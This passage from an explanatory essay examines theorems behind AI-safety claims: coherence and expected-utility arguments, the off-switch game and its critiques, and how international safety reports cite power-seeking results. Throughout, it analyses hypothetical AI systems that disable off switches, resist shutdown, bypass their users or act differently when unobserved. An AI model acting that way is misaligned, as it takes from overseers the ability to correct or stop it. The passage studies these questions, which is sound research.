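A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses whatever happens. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. You offer them 0.8 apples for heads and 0.8 apples for tails. They value the offer at 0.48 + 0.56 = 1.04 apples, so they give you a whole apple for it and are certain to get back only 0.8. The argument gives a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but it doesn't limit what the person wants, and expected utility requires consistent preferences as well as consistent beliefs.

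The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the claim. Suppose that taking an umbrella scores 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it at home scores 0 in the rain and 8 in the dry. Taking it is better if the probability of rain is above 3/8, and leaving it is better below that, so each choice maximises expected utility for some probability of rain. Leaving it at home and also wearing painful shoes scores 0 in the rain and 4 in the dry. That choice is dominated, because taking the umbrella scores higher in either weather, so no probabilities make it the best one. Here the theorem does show that anyone whose choice isn't dominated acts as if they had probabilities. But it assumes they already have the scores. Somebody who couldn't say whether a dry head was better or worse than free hands would have no scores, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

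### An agent that can't rank everything

Thornley's main argument is that an agent can lack a preference in two ways, and that the completeness axiom allows only one of them. He is answering the common assumption that the axiom is harmless because an agent has to choose something and will reveal what it prefers when it does. The axiom allows indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to either pot will make you prefer it. But you might also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may still leave you without one. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so it can't be an expected utility maximiser.

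Suppose a machine has the egg and a dollar. It prefers the two together to the egg alone, but has a gap between the album and each of those options. It might trade the egg and the dollar for the album, since it doesn't prefer them to the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing, just as the pizza eater lost a penny.

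The pizza eater wanted to make each trade, or at least wanted the first one enough to pay for it. The machine has no preference for making either of its trades, so it can refuse one without going against its preferences. Thornley gives it a rule never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the machine has given up A for the album, the rule stops it from accepting A-minus, so it keeps the album and has lost nothing by its own standards.

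Thornley shows that the rule never makes the machine choose something it likes less, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it plans ahead. Suppose it turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. Because it planned ahead, at least one of these isn't worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires Z. Z can't be worse than Y, because then by transitivity it would also be worse than X, leaving only options worse than X, which planning ahead rules out. A machine that faced surprise offers might be left with only options worse than one it had turned down, but so might an expected utility maximiser that didn't know what was coming.

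The machine still isn't maximising expected utility over eggs, albums and dollars. One day it might swap the album for the egg alone, and another day it might refuse to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. For a utility function to fit both choices, the egg alone would need at least as much utility as the album, and the album at least as much as the egg with a dollar. But the machine always prefers to have the dollar, so the egg with a dollar would need more utility than the egg alone.

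Economists have long doubted completeness. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes Robert Aumann, one of the economists Omohundro credited with extending the theorem, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. The paper then represents incomplete preferences with a family of utility functions instead of one. Two functions would be enough for the machine with the egg, one that ranks the album above both versions of the egg and one that ranks it below them. The machine prefers one thing to another only when both functions agree, as they do about the dollar.

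Thornley shows that the threat of losing money is not enough to rule out preferential gaps in advanced AI, which removes a premise that the argument for the slogan needs. He doesn't show that advanced AI will have such gaps. The arguments for the other axioms may also be weakened because, as Thornley notes, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps assumes completeness when arguing for transitivity, independence and continuity. Bales partly disagrees. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how a machine behaves, but he says so only in a footnote, without argument.

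### Is the definition too narrow?

Much of the response to Thornley's post was about its title. By "coherence theorem" he means a theorem that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as expected utility maximisers. Critics objected that this definition was his own. Yudkowsky had used the term for any result that connects some kind of self-defeating behaviour with some kind of inconsistency, and many such results exist.

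One commenter proved such a theorem, which starts from the absence of a money pump and reaches a conclusion about consistent preferences. It concerns a machine that has a price for moving from any situation to any other, with a negative price if it would have to be paid to move. If the machine would pay $2 to go from X to Y and $1 to go from Y to Z, and would then return from Z to X for free, a trader could take it round in a circle and collect $3 each time. A machine that can't be exploited this way must therefore demand payment for the trip back. As the commenter acknowledged, the proof also assumes completeness, because the machine has a price for every possible move.

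Another reply is that by Thornley's standard there would be no impossibility theorems about voting either. People summarise Kenneth Arrow's theorem as "no voting system is fair", but it applies when voters rank at least three options, and it replaces "fair" with a few specific conditions. No theorem proves the summary without any such conditions, but that isn't a good reason to deny that Arrow's theorem exists.

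These replies are fair criticisms of the title. Any summary of a theorem in ordinary English leaves something out, but this omission matters a great deal, because whether an advanced AI would have complete preferences is a large part of what the slogan claims to settle. Thornley answered that writers who had the complete class theorem in mind could have said so and included its assumptions. He and the commenter ended up agreeing about the mathematics, but still disagreed about whether anyone had made a serious mistake. The commenter thought it was more important for writers to flag the assumption that an AI has goals at all.

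### Any behaviour maximises something

That assumption had been disputed since 2018, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah published *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a critique of the slogan. Shah begins by accepting the claim that Thornley later denied, that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. He objects that even if this is true, we can infer nothing from it about what an AI will do.

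A robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect utility maximiser if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly the movements it does make, and 0 to every other history. There is a utility function like this for any behaviour, including harmless behaviour. So the fact that a machine maximises some utility function doesn't mean that it is dangerous, or even that it pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

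The trick works because the utilities attach to whole histories. People who buy a return ticket to Paris end up where they started with less money, but they got the few days in Paris that they wanted. If utilities attached only to the final state, they would have lost the money for nothing. To get from "maximises expected utility" to a machine that hoards resources, a writer has to add that the machine's utility depends on outcomes and not on the route to them. Yudkowsky's essay makes assumptions of this kind, which the slogan leaves out. His hospital administrator cares only about the number of lives saved, and his fruit trader prefers more of each kind of fruit to less.

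*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) tries to describe such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that an observer can always invent a utility function for the twitching robot, but the robot may also have real internal preferences, which may conflict with each other. As an analogy, she describes couples in two parked cars. The first couple are enjoying sitting together, while the second are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple have resolved their argument.

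Her more realistic example is an assistant program that agrees to buy you a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. The program probably wants you to have both a good membership and money, and weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, though it may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. If it is inconsistent, then you, its developers and the program itself all have a reason to change it. Competition from less wasteful programs would add to the pressure. Grace expects such changes would usually produce a more consistent version of the same program, which would also pursue its goals more effectively.

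Grace claims that incoherence creates a pressure that probably pushes towards goal-directed behaviour, but she does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. She writes that we don't know how strong the pressure is, and that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. It may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. Her claim is much easier to defend than the slogan, but it depends on facts about training, competition and the internal workings of machines, which no representation theorem could supply.

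### How strong is the pressure?

Bales gives some reasons to think it might be quite weak. Company boards face intense competition, and many of them decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's are cyclic, like the pizza eater's. Companies carry on like this, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

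To exploit an inconsistency in a machine's preferences, someone would have to know about it, want to use it, and have the right things to trade. Even then, it might be easier to lie to the machine or threaten it, and consistent preferences don't protect against fraud. Making a machine fully consistent also takes effort that developers could spend on something else, and exact expected utility calculations become too long to carry out in a detailed model of the world. Bales concludes that developers and market forces will probably not make AI immune to every money pump, but he thinks they may well make it somewhat more consistent, particularly in the situations it meets most often.

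*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the argument with similar care. An agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it back where it started, so over time competition "may" select for agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective. The paper describes the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback, then presents an alternative model of agents as predictors of their environment.

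Some defenders have moved the argument from theorems to training. They say developers grade AI systems on results, and a strategy that keeps cycling through the same options gets bad grades, so training will favour systems that act as if they had consistent rankings. This prediction is plausible, but it still assumes that the system cares about little except outcomes. Critics give the example of a classroom of teenagers with a pretend stock market and pretend money. If the students only want to make the prices display funny numbers, they will ignore one easy profit after another without failing at anything they care about. A defender answered that those students would soon run out of money, and that the consistent traders would then dominate the market. This reply repeats Grace's point about competition, and it works if running out of money would eliminate a badly trained AI.

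Other recent work treats the axioms as properties a designer could choose or a tester could check. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for deliberately giving up completeness and continuity. Non-Archimedean utilities violate continuity because they let one consideration outweigh any amount of another. If the paper is right, a safe AI would, by design, not be an expected utility maximiser in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

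*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using representation theorems to test AI models. One test relies on Afriat's theorem, which gives the exact condition under which a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a model spends $10 on five oranges when it could have bought five apples and an orange for $7. When the prices swap, it spends $11 on five apples and an orange, though five oranges would have cost $5. Each time it bought the more expensive basket, so no utility function that ranks more fruit above less is consistent with both purchases. Here the experimenter checks whether the model meets the theorem's condition, whereas the slogan assumes it does. Passing the test would show only that those purchases were consistent.

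### Nothing to check it against

The argument about expected utility has no agreed text, whereas Turner and his critic could both quote the same version of the same paper when they argued about the power-seeking theorems. *Math for AI safety* gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay insists that it is not the main one and may not be a coherence theorem at all, and that thinking otherwise is the most common mistake in these debates. Cox's theorem, another candidate, doesn't involve preferences. The complete class theorem is the best candidate, but it assumes two of the disputed axioms.

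An error is hard to correct when there is no abstract to revise and no journal to write to. To show that people had made the mistake, Thornley had to compile an appendix of quotations from papers, essays and forum comments going back to Omohundro. The commenter who had proved the small theorem about prices replied that Thornley's reading of those quotations was unreasonable.

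## What did popular books make of the off-switch game?

The fourth slogan, that a machine unsure of what people want will let them switch it off, makes advanced AI sound safe, whereas the slogans about power, control and expected utility make it sound dangerous. Unlike the claim about expected utility, this slogan has a definite source. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved the theorem behind it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), and one of those colleagues, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, explained the theorem to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). Because Russell helped write both, it is fairly easy to see what happened to the assumptions between the paper and the book.

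### Three choices

A robot is considering an action without knowing how good it would be for the human it works for. It has three choices:

- Act at once, bypassing the human. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce the plan and wait. The human then either lets the robot go ahead or switches it off.

The robot's only aim is to do as well as possible for the human, so they share a single payoff. The human knows what the action is worth to her but can't write her preferences down correctly as an instruction.

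Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 chance that the action brings a benefit of 10 and a 0.4 chance that it brings a harm of 8. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the human always allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, more than either alternative.

The theorem holds whatever the robot believes about the action. If the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it benefits her, then waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both benefit and harm. The gain over the next best choice is the smaller of the expected benefit the robot would forgo by switching off (here 6) and the expected harm it would risk by acting (here 0.4 × 8 = 3.2). This is a version of a result in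 decision theory that free information can't make a decision worse on average, because you can always ignore it. Here the information is the human's choice, from which the robot learns whether the action is good.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision at a rate e, regardless of which decision is right, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 3.2e, or 6 − 9.2e. Once e passes about 0.35, waiting is worth less than the 2.8 the robot can expect from acting without asking. This threshold depends heavily on how confident the robot is.

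| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a robot certain of the benefit of acting gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human, and that any chance of human error gives it a reason to act without waiting. The slogan leaves out half of the condition, because in their summary the incentive to defer comes from the robot's uncertainty together with the assumption that the human is good at acting on her preferences.

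Their model of human error is a little kinder than the one in the table, because the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how sharply the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her overrides aren't random, and the second is what it would lose if they were. A robot that is nearly certain of its guess and works for an erratic human will therefore not wait for her decision. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

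Later papers looked at human error more closely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the game to humans who may be irrational in other ways. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the human send the robot information about her preferences, and concludes that if she is imperfectly rational, uncertainty is a *necessary* condition for the robot to leave its off switch alone. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will, though the result is easy to misquote that way. The robot in the top row of the table is very uncertain and still bypasses a human who is wrong 40% of the time.

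### The limits in the paper

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants waits more readily but does less for its user, and that this loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. They recommend an "appropriate level" of uncertainty because an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

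"The Off-Switch Game" describes its game as a simplified stand-in for situations with many people, many machines and decisions spread over time, and expresses the belief that the core insights will generalise. It leaves several complications to future work, including errors in the robot's model, a series of decisions instead of one, and a human who isn't sure what the robot is planning.

"The Off-Switch Game" lists as an important limitation, in its conclusion, that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide. With the numbers above, if the robot could find out for certain whether the action is good by reading the human's old messages, doing that and then choosing correctly would be worth 6, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the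 time would be worth 5.08. The robot would therefore do better by disabling the switch, even though it is still uncertain when it makes this choice and still wants only what is good for her.

### How *Human Compatible* presents the result

Russell explains the game with a robot called Robbie, who could book an expensive hotel for his employer, Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Booking it straight away is worth 10 on average, and dropping the matter is worth 0. If he asks first, there is a 40% chance that she says no, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she says yes, which is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average. The general proof is in an endnote and takes only a few lines.

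Russell is unusually frank about his assumptions in the chapter with this example. Before he gets to the game, he tells readers that a theorem about the real world needs axioms that are true of the real world. He gives the example of engineers, who can safely assume a beam is rigid if it would bend only slightly, although no real beam is perfectly rigid. Russell says that he will typically assume a rational human, which is "a bit like assuming a rigid beam" but probably much worse, since people are not even close to rational. He thinks the theorems still hold with a certain amount of randomness in human behaviour, but says it is far from clear what happens with the other complexities of real people.

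After the hotel example, Russell makes two changes to the model. First, he adds a penalty for bothering Harriet, which makes Robbie ask less often. In the first example, a penalty above 3.2 would stop the robot from asking even a perfect human, and at 99% confidence a penalty above 0.08 would be enough. Second, he lets Harriet sometimes make mistakes, which makes Robbie less inclined to defer to her. Russell illustrates this with a naughty two-year-old on the freeway, where the paper used a toddler. He considers both results desirable. He then makes a prediction about future research, saying he is confident that the connection between deference and uncertainty will survive further elaborations of the model.

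But readers have already met the result in the previous chapter. There Russell answers an imagined reader who accepts that AI poses a problem but doubts it can be solved: "Yes, there is a solution." He sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. He then writes that a machine uncertain of the true objective will "defer to humans and allow itself to be switched off", which is the slogan almost word for word. In this passage he doesn't mention a rational human, any limit on how burdensome asking can be, or the possibility that the robot has other ways to learn.

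Russell repeats the claim in the final chapter, writing that machines designed in this way will ask permission and that "they will allow themselves to be switched off". In the next paragraph, he acknowledges that the results are for a simplified and idealised setting and says he believes they will carry over to more realistic ones. The book therefore gives the conditions, most of them in one chapter, but a reader who remembers only the three principles would think that the machine lets people switch it off because it is humble.

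Russell also goes beyond the theorem when he calls a machine's uncertainty about its goal "essential" if people are to be able to turn it off, which implies that nothing else could work. Within the game this is nearly right, because a robot that cares only about the human's benefit, and is certain what that benefit is, has no reason to defer to someone who makes mistakes. But designers could instead give a robot a large enough reward for obeying shutdown orders that it would obey them even if it were certain of its goal. Such a robot might well cause other trouble, which the off-switch game doesn't address.

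A few pages later, Russell allows that uncertainty "may not be the only way". He discusses the logician Moshe Vardi's suggestion of giving the robot the goal of fetching the coffee *without disabling its off switch*. Russell answers that an intelligent machine with a reason to get round a prohibition will find a loophole, such as surrounding the switch with a moat full of piranhas. This argument is reasonable, and centuries of loopholes in tax law support it, but it is informal.

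### What "provably beneficial" promises

The chapter containing the off-switch game is called "Provably Beneficial AI". On its first page Russell says the phrase is "an aspiration rather than a promise".

He also describes the kind of theorem he would like somebody to prove one day. It would assume a machine with specified components, each with its own learning algorithm, connected to each other and to the environment in a specified way. It would show that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour is very close in value for people to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. The result would have to hold however intelligent the components became. Russell writes that we are a long way from proving anything like this for really intelligent machines in the real world.

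He even explains how such a proof, if one existed, might fail. Cryptographers proved that certain systems for protecting passwords were secure, but attackers got around the proofs by listening to the keyboard or measuring the voltage on the power line, because the proofs had treated a physical process as purely digital. Similarly, a program that could not rewrite its own code might learn to persuade people to rewrite it. Smith described the same mistake in the radar at Thule, whose designers had not accounted for the moon.

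The off-switch theorem is a much smaller result than the one Russell hopes for. It covers a single decision by a robot whose goal is already the right one. Readers can easily confuse the two, since the chapter is titled "Provably Beneficial AI" and contains a proof. The title describes an aspiration, and it is easy to repeat without the page that qualifies it.

### A robot with an error in its program

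In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) dropped the assumption that the system has a correct model of what people might want. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In his example, the system doesn't know which of two equally likely kinds of human it is working for. A risky action is worth 2 to the first kind and −50 to the second, while a safe action is worth 1 to both. Nine systems in ten calculate these values correctly. In the tenth, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the system values the risky action at 2 for the first kind of human and 54 for the second.

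The faulty system is as uncertain as the others about which kind of human it has, but nothing the human does can change its choice, because it rates the risky action higher in both cases. It ignores an order to take the safe action, and it would also ignore a shutdown instruction if the designers added one. The disaster happens when a faulty system is paired with the second kind of human, which occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's average payoff is negative.

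Carey tried several repairs:

- The designers can hard-code the system to obey the shutdown instruction. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any system that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. If a faulty system can avoid the situation in which the instruction would reach it, however, it will.
- They can give the system a large reward for shutting down, but then the sound systems shut down too.
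- They can make the system indifferent, by paying it as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. This works if avoiding the button costs the system a little. It fails if avoiding the button brings a small gain, for instance because the system can reuse the button's parts.

These failures matter because the shutdown problem includes requirements that the off-switch game doesn't test. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* lists three requirements: people can safely turn the system off, the system neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and it otherwise works effectively. Most simple repairs meet one requirement but undermine another.

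Carey makes clear that none of this contradicts the theorem, which requires the robot to draw correct conclusions about the human from what it sees. The faulty system can't do that. He objects that an off switch is meant for cases where the designers have got something wrong, while the theorem assumes they have got the most important things right. He writes that these theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless the designers can guarantee that.

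Russell discusses a version of this in his book. Suppose Robbie is sure that Harriet values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, when she really values it at 12. As evidence comes in, Robbie grows more certain that the figure is 25 cents, the closest he can get to the truth, and eventually he stops asking. Russell compares him at this point to "the bad old AI systems with fixed objectives".

Russell's remedy is to give some probability to every logically possible preference. He acknowledges that this is hard. Harriet may value paperclips differently at weekends, or she may care about something nobody thought to list, such as the colour of the sky. Robbie would have to notice that her choices don't fit any of his theories and infer that something is missing. Russell knew of no working robot that could do this. The remedy would also help only if the program that carried it out had no errors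 like the misplaced plus sign.

### A robot that has learned enough

The other well-known objection doesn't depend on an initial programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes people telling an uncertain AI to let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. The AI does better by observing them to learn what they know and then pursuing the goal itself. The original paper describes this limitation in its conclusion, and the Arbital article uses it as an argument against the whole approach.

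Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley, and an assistance game is any game like this one, in which a machine tries to satisfy preferences it doesn't know.) An AI has three equally likely theories, that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer screams and lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the AI then picks one of the other two, it has an even chance of being right. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they really want, which probably overlaps with whatever the AI is trying to achieve. With only two theories left, the overlap must be at least 50% for shutdown to be the better choice, but with a million theories a tiny overlap would be enough.

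So far this supports Russell. But the AI can also resist shutdown, find out which of its theories is correct, and act on that one. This is the best option by the AI's own standards. If its theories differ only over which colour of office supplies people want, the AI will learn their favourite colour and fill the world with office supplies, even if people want something else entirely.

Russell had already asked in *Human Compatible* whether a robot that keeps learning will eventually stop deferring, and had answered "yes and yes". The first yes covers the harmless case, in which Harriet's true preferences were among those Robbie considered possible. He becomes certain of the right ones, and she never has a reason to switch him off. The second yes covers cases like the 12-cent paperclip, in which her true preferences were not among those he considered possible.

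Russell's replies to Astral Codex Ten were more combative. The post had argued that designers who can't write down human preferences would now have to write down a correct rule for learning them, which only moves the problem up a level. Russell answered that by this standard, writing a program to find square roots and proving it correct would be no better than guessing them, and computer science would never have made progress. He also maintained that the AI would still let people shut it off, for the reasons in the original paper, and that critics should think of the AI as starting from weak beliefs and converging gradually.

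Yudkowsky, whose institute had raised the objection, agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that looking for one is progress. But he wrote that if the rule leads the AI to the wrong goal, "its metaness doesn't help at all on corrigibility". Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that a robot that ends up with the right goal doesn't need an off switch, and Russell concedes with his second yes that a robot that has settled on the wrong goal won't respect one. They disagree about how likely designers are to write a learning rule that leads to the right goal, and about what happens while the robot is still learning. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer for as long as the human is its best source of information, and people might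 use that time to notice and correct a fault. The off-switch game can't show how long this period would last, because it consists of a single decision.

### A robot that knows something its user doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, keeps the assumptions that the human is rational, that the human and the robot share a goal, and that the robot loses nothing by asking. It changes only what each of them knows. In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the action, but in this version the robot may have information the human lacks.

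In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0. Only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

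| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running anything. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she says no. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she says yes. Always asking is worth 1 on average across the two versions.

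The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that a question means modern code, and she says yes only if she has version 2.0. The payoffs in the four cases are 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the pair can do. So an assistant that has exactly the same goals as its perfectly rational user bypasses her half the time. In one case out of four, it does something she would have stopped if she had known what it knew.

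The assistant could simply tell her which code it has. She could then approve only the two good cases, raising the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. The same holds if the human already knows everything the assistant knows, as in the original game.

Partial measures are less dependable. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best arrangement has the assistant run one type of code without asking. Their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she has less control. Letting the assistant send a slightly wider range of messages can also reduce her control. In one construction, adding a single message makes the assistant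 go from always asking to almost never asking.

These results still assume a single decision, a rational human, and an AI that loses nothing by asking. Garber and colleagues say the main results of the original game require that last assumption too. They call the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does "a major limitation" of those results, because people worry about shutdown mainly with powerful systems, which might have a great deal of private information. Russell had written in *Human Compatible* that uncertainty would let us switch a machine off "even when it's more intelligent than us". Such a machine would usually know things its users don't, a case the original theorem doesn't cover.

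## How have risk arguments and official reports used these results?

Policymakers are more likely to come across these theorems in an official report than in a journal or a popular book. The most prominent reports are a series of shared summaries of the science that came out of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The series has had three main editions: an interim report in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and another in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired all three, about thirty governments nominated experts to advise on them, and Russell was a senior adviser each time.

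The reports describe evidence and make no policy recommendations, so a theorem's influence in them depends on how they word it. The 2024 and 2025 reports described the power-seeking theorems quite differently. The 2026 report left the theorems out of its section on loss of control, where they had appeared before.

### "A randomly chosen goal"

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) states in a single bold sentence that future AI agents may use strategies that hinder human control, but that it is unclear how well the mathematics behind this finding will apply to real systems. Someone who reads only the bold type will still see this caveat, which is missing from the title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

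According to the next few lines, in mathematical models of idealised agents that pursue goals and plan well, many of the agents would obstruct people who tried to interfere, and many would also tend to seek power by accumulating resources, interfering with oversight and avoiding deactivation. "Many" is more cautious than the theorems' "most", and "idealised" roughly stands in for "optimal". The passage omits the symmetry condition on the environment. It also lists more behaviours than the theorems on power-seeking cover. Those theorems cover avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but leave accumulating resources as a conjecture.

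Surprisingly, this passage cites *The Off-Switch Game*, among other works, for agents resisting interference, while *Human Compatible* uses it to explain why a machine would let people switch it off. Both uses have a basis in the paper. A robot gains nothing by waiting for a human if it is sure of its goal, but it gains something if it is unsure and the human is good at deciding. A policymaker who came across the theorem in both places could easily mistake it for two different theorems.

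The report then warns that drawing real-world implications is "not straightforward". It explains that most of the research assumes developers train a system on "a randomly chosen goal", while in practice they have a lot of influence over which goals it might acquire. This is the main gap in the argument, and the report usefully brings it to governments' attention.

The warning, though, describes the research's assumptions loosely. Turner and colleagues don't model training, and their theorem counts reward functions without drawing one at random. The writers also apply the warning to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, whose six assumptions about reward include nothing about random goals. The agent in that argument tries to control its reward because of what it has learned about where reward comes from, so the fact that developers don't pick goals at random is not a reason to dismiss the argument.

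The writers also cite J. D. Gallow's philosophical paper *Instrumental divergence* for the point that a random goal doesn't imply all the behaviours on the list. They include Krakovna and Kramar among the works that support the worry under more realistic circumstances, "although weakly as of this writing".

### Equally likely ways to generalise

In 2024, the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* cited the paper by Krakovna and Kramar alongside several others for its claim about power-seeking. Eight months later, the full report (Bengio, 2025) cited that paper alone for its central claim about power-seeking, that some mathematical models suggest "most possible ways to generalise" from training would lead a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system to undermine control or otherwise seek power. The full report lists the paper by Turner and colleagues among closely related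 results.

This theorem was a better choice because it takes training into account. It also partly answers the 2024 caveat about developers' influence, because developers influence a system's goals mainly through training, and Krakovna and Kramar count the goals that still fit after training.

The caveat changed to match, and the writers warn that some key models "wrongly assume, for the sake of simplicity", that all possible ways of generalising are equally likely. An example from elsewhere in the same section shows why this matters. When an owner scolds a dog for jumping on the sofa, the dog may learn to stay off the sofa, or to stay off only while the owner is at home. If these two lessons are equally likely, the dog has an even chance of misbehaving when the owner goes out. Suppose we add two more lessons, staying off while *anybody* is at home and staying off while the car is in the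 drive. If all four are equally likely, the chance that the dog gets on the sofa once everyone has driven away is three in four, even though the dog and its training are the same.

The 2025 report includes some evidence that training favours some lessons over others. Problems with generalisation have typically declined when developers gave systems more feedback or a wider range of examples, and there was little evidence at the time that such problems were a major cause of misbehaviour in general-purpose AI. But a more capable system could misgeneralise in ways that a simpler one can't. A system that can tell when people are watching could learn the dog's second lesson, though according to the report, the available evidence did not show how likely that was.

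They also raise a deeper problem that the 2024 edition doesn't mention. Many of the models rely on the concept of an AI system's "goals", which researchers don't understand well and can't observe directly in today's general-purpose systems. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal in the form of a reward function. If that describes the system poorly, counting reward functions won't help much, even with careful weighting.

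The 2025 caveats are sharper than those of 2024, but they are easier to miss because they come in a separate paragraph after the claim. The paragraph with the claim ends by saying that if training gives a capable system the "wrong goals", the models suggest these goals will "disproportionately" lead to behaviour that undermines control. The theorem is about all the goals that fit the training data, not mistaken goals in particular, and it applies to mistaken goals only if they are a fair sample of the rest. The coin-collecting agent described a page earlier acquired a wrong goal, which led it to walk to the wrong place but not to undermine control.

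The writers also give an informal version of the result, in which most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer who might interfere, so a system has an incentive to escape the overseer's control. They quote Russell's line about a robot that wants only to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". This argument is good, but the theorems don't prove it. The model used by Turner and colleagues contains no overseer. In the hub example, the robot avoids shutdown because two of the three possible endings lie elsewhere.

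The coffee argument would remain without the theorems, because it doesn't need symmetrical environments or a count of reward functions. However, it shows only why a robot that cares about nothing but coffee would resist shutdown, and leaves open how many systems will be like that. The theorems seem to supply that number, but the writers say the assumption that turns the count of reward functions into a probability is wrong.

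The "closely related results" in the 2025 passage include work by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, who don't count goals. The passage also no longer cites Gallow's paper, the only philosophical objection it had included.

### Experiments in place of theorems

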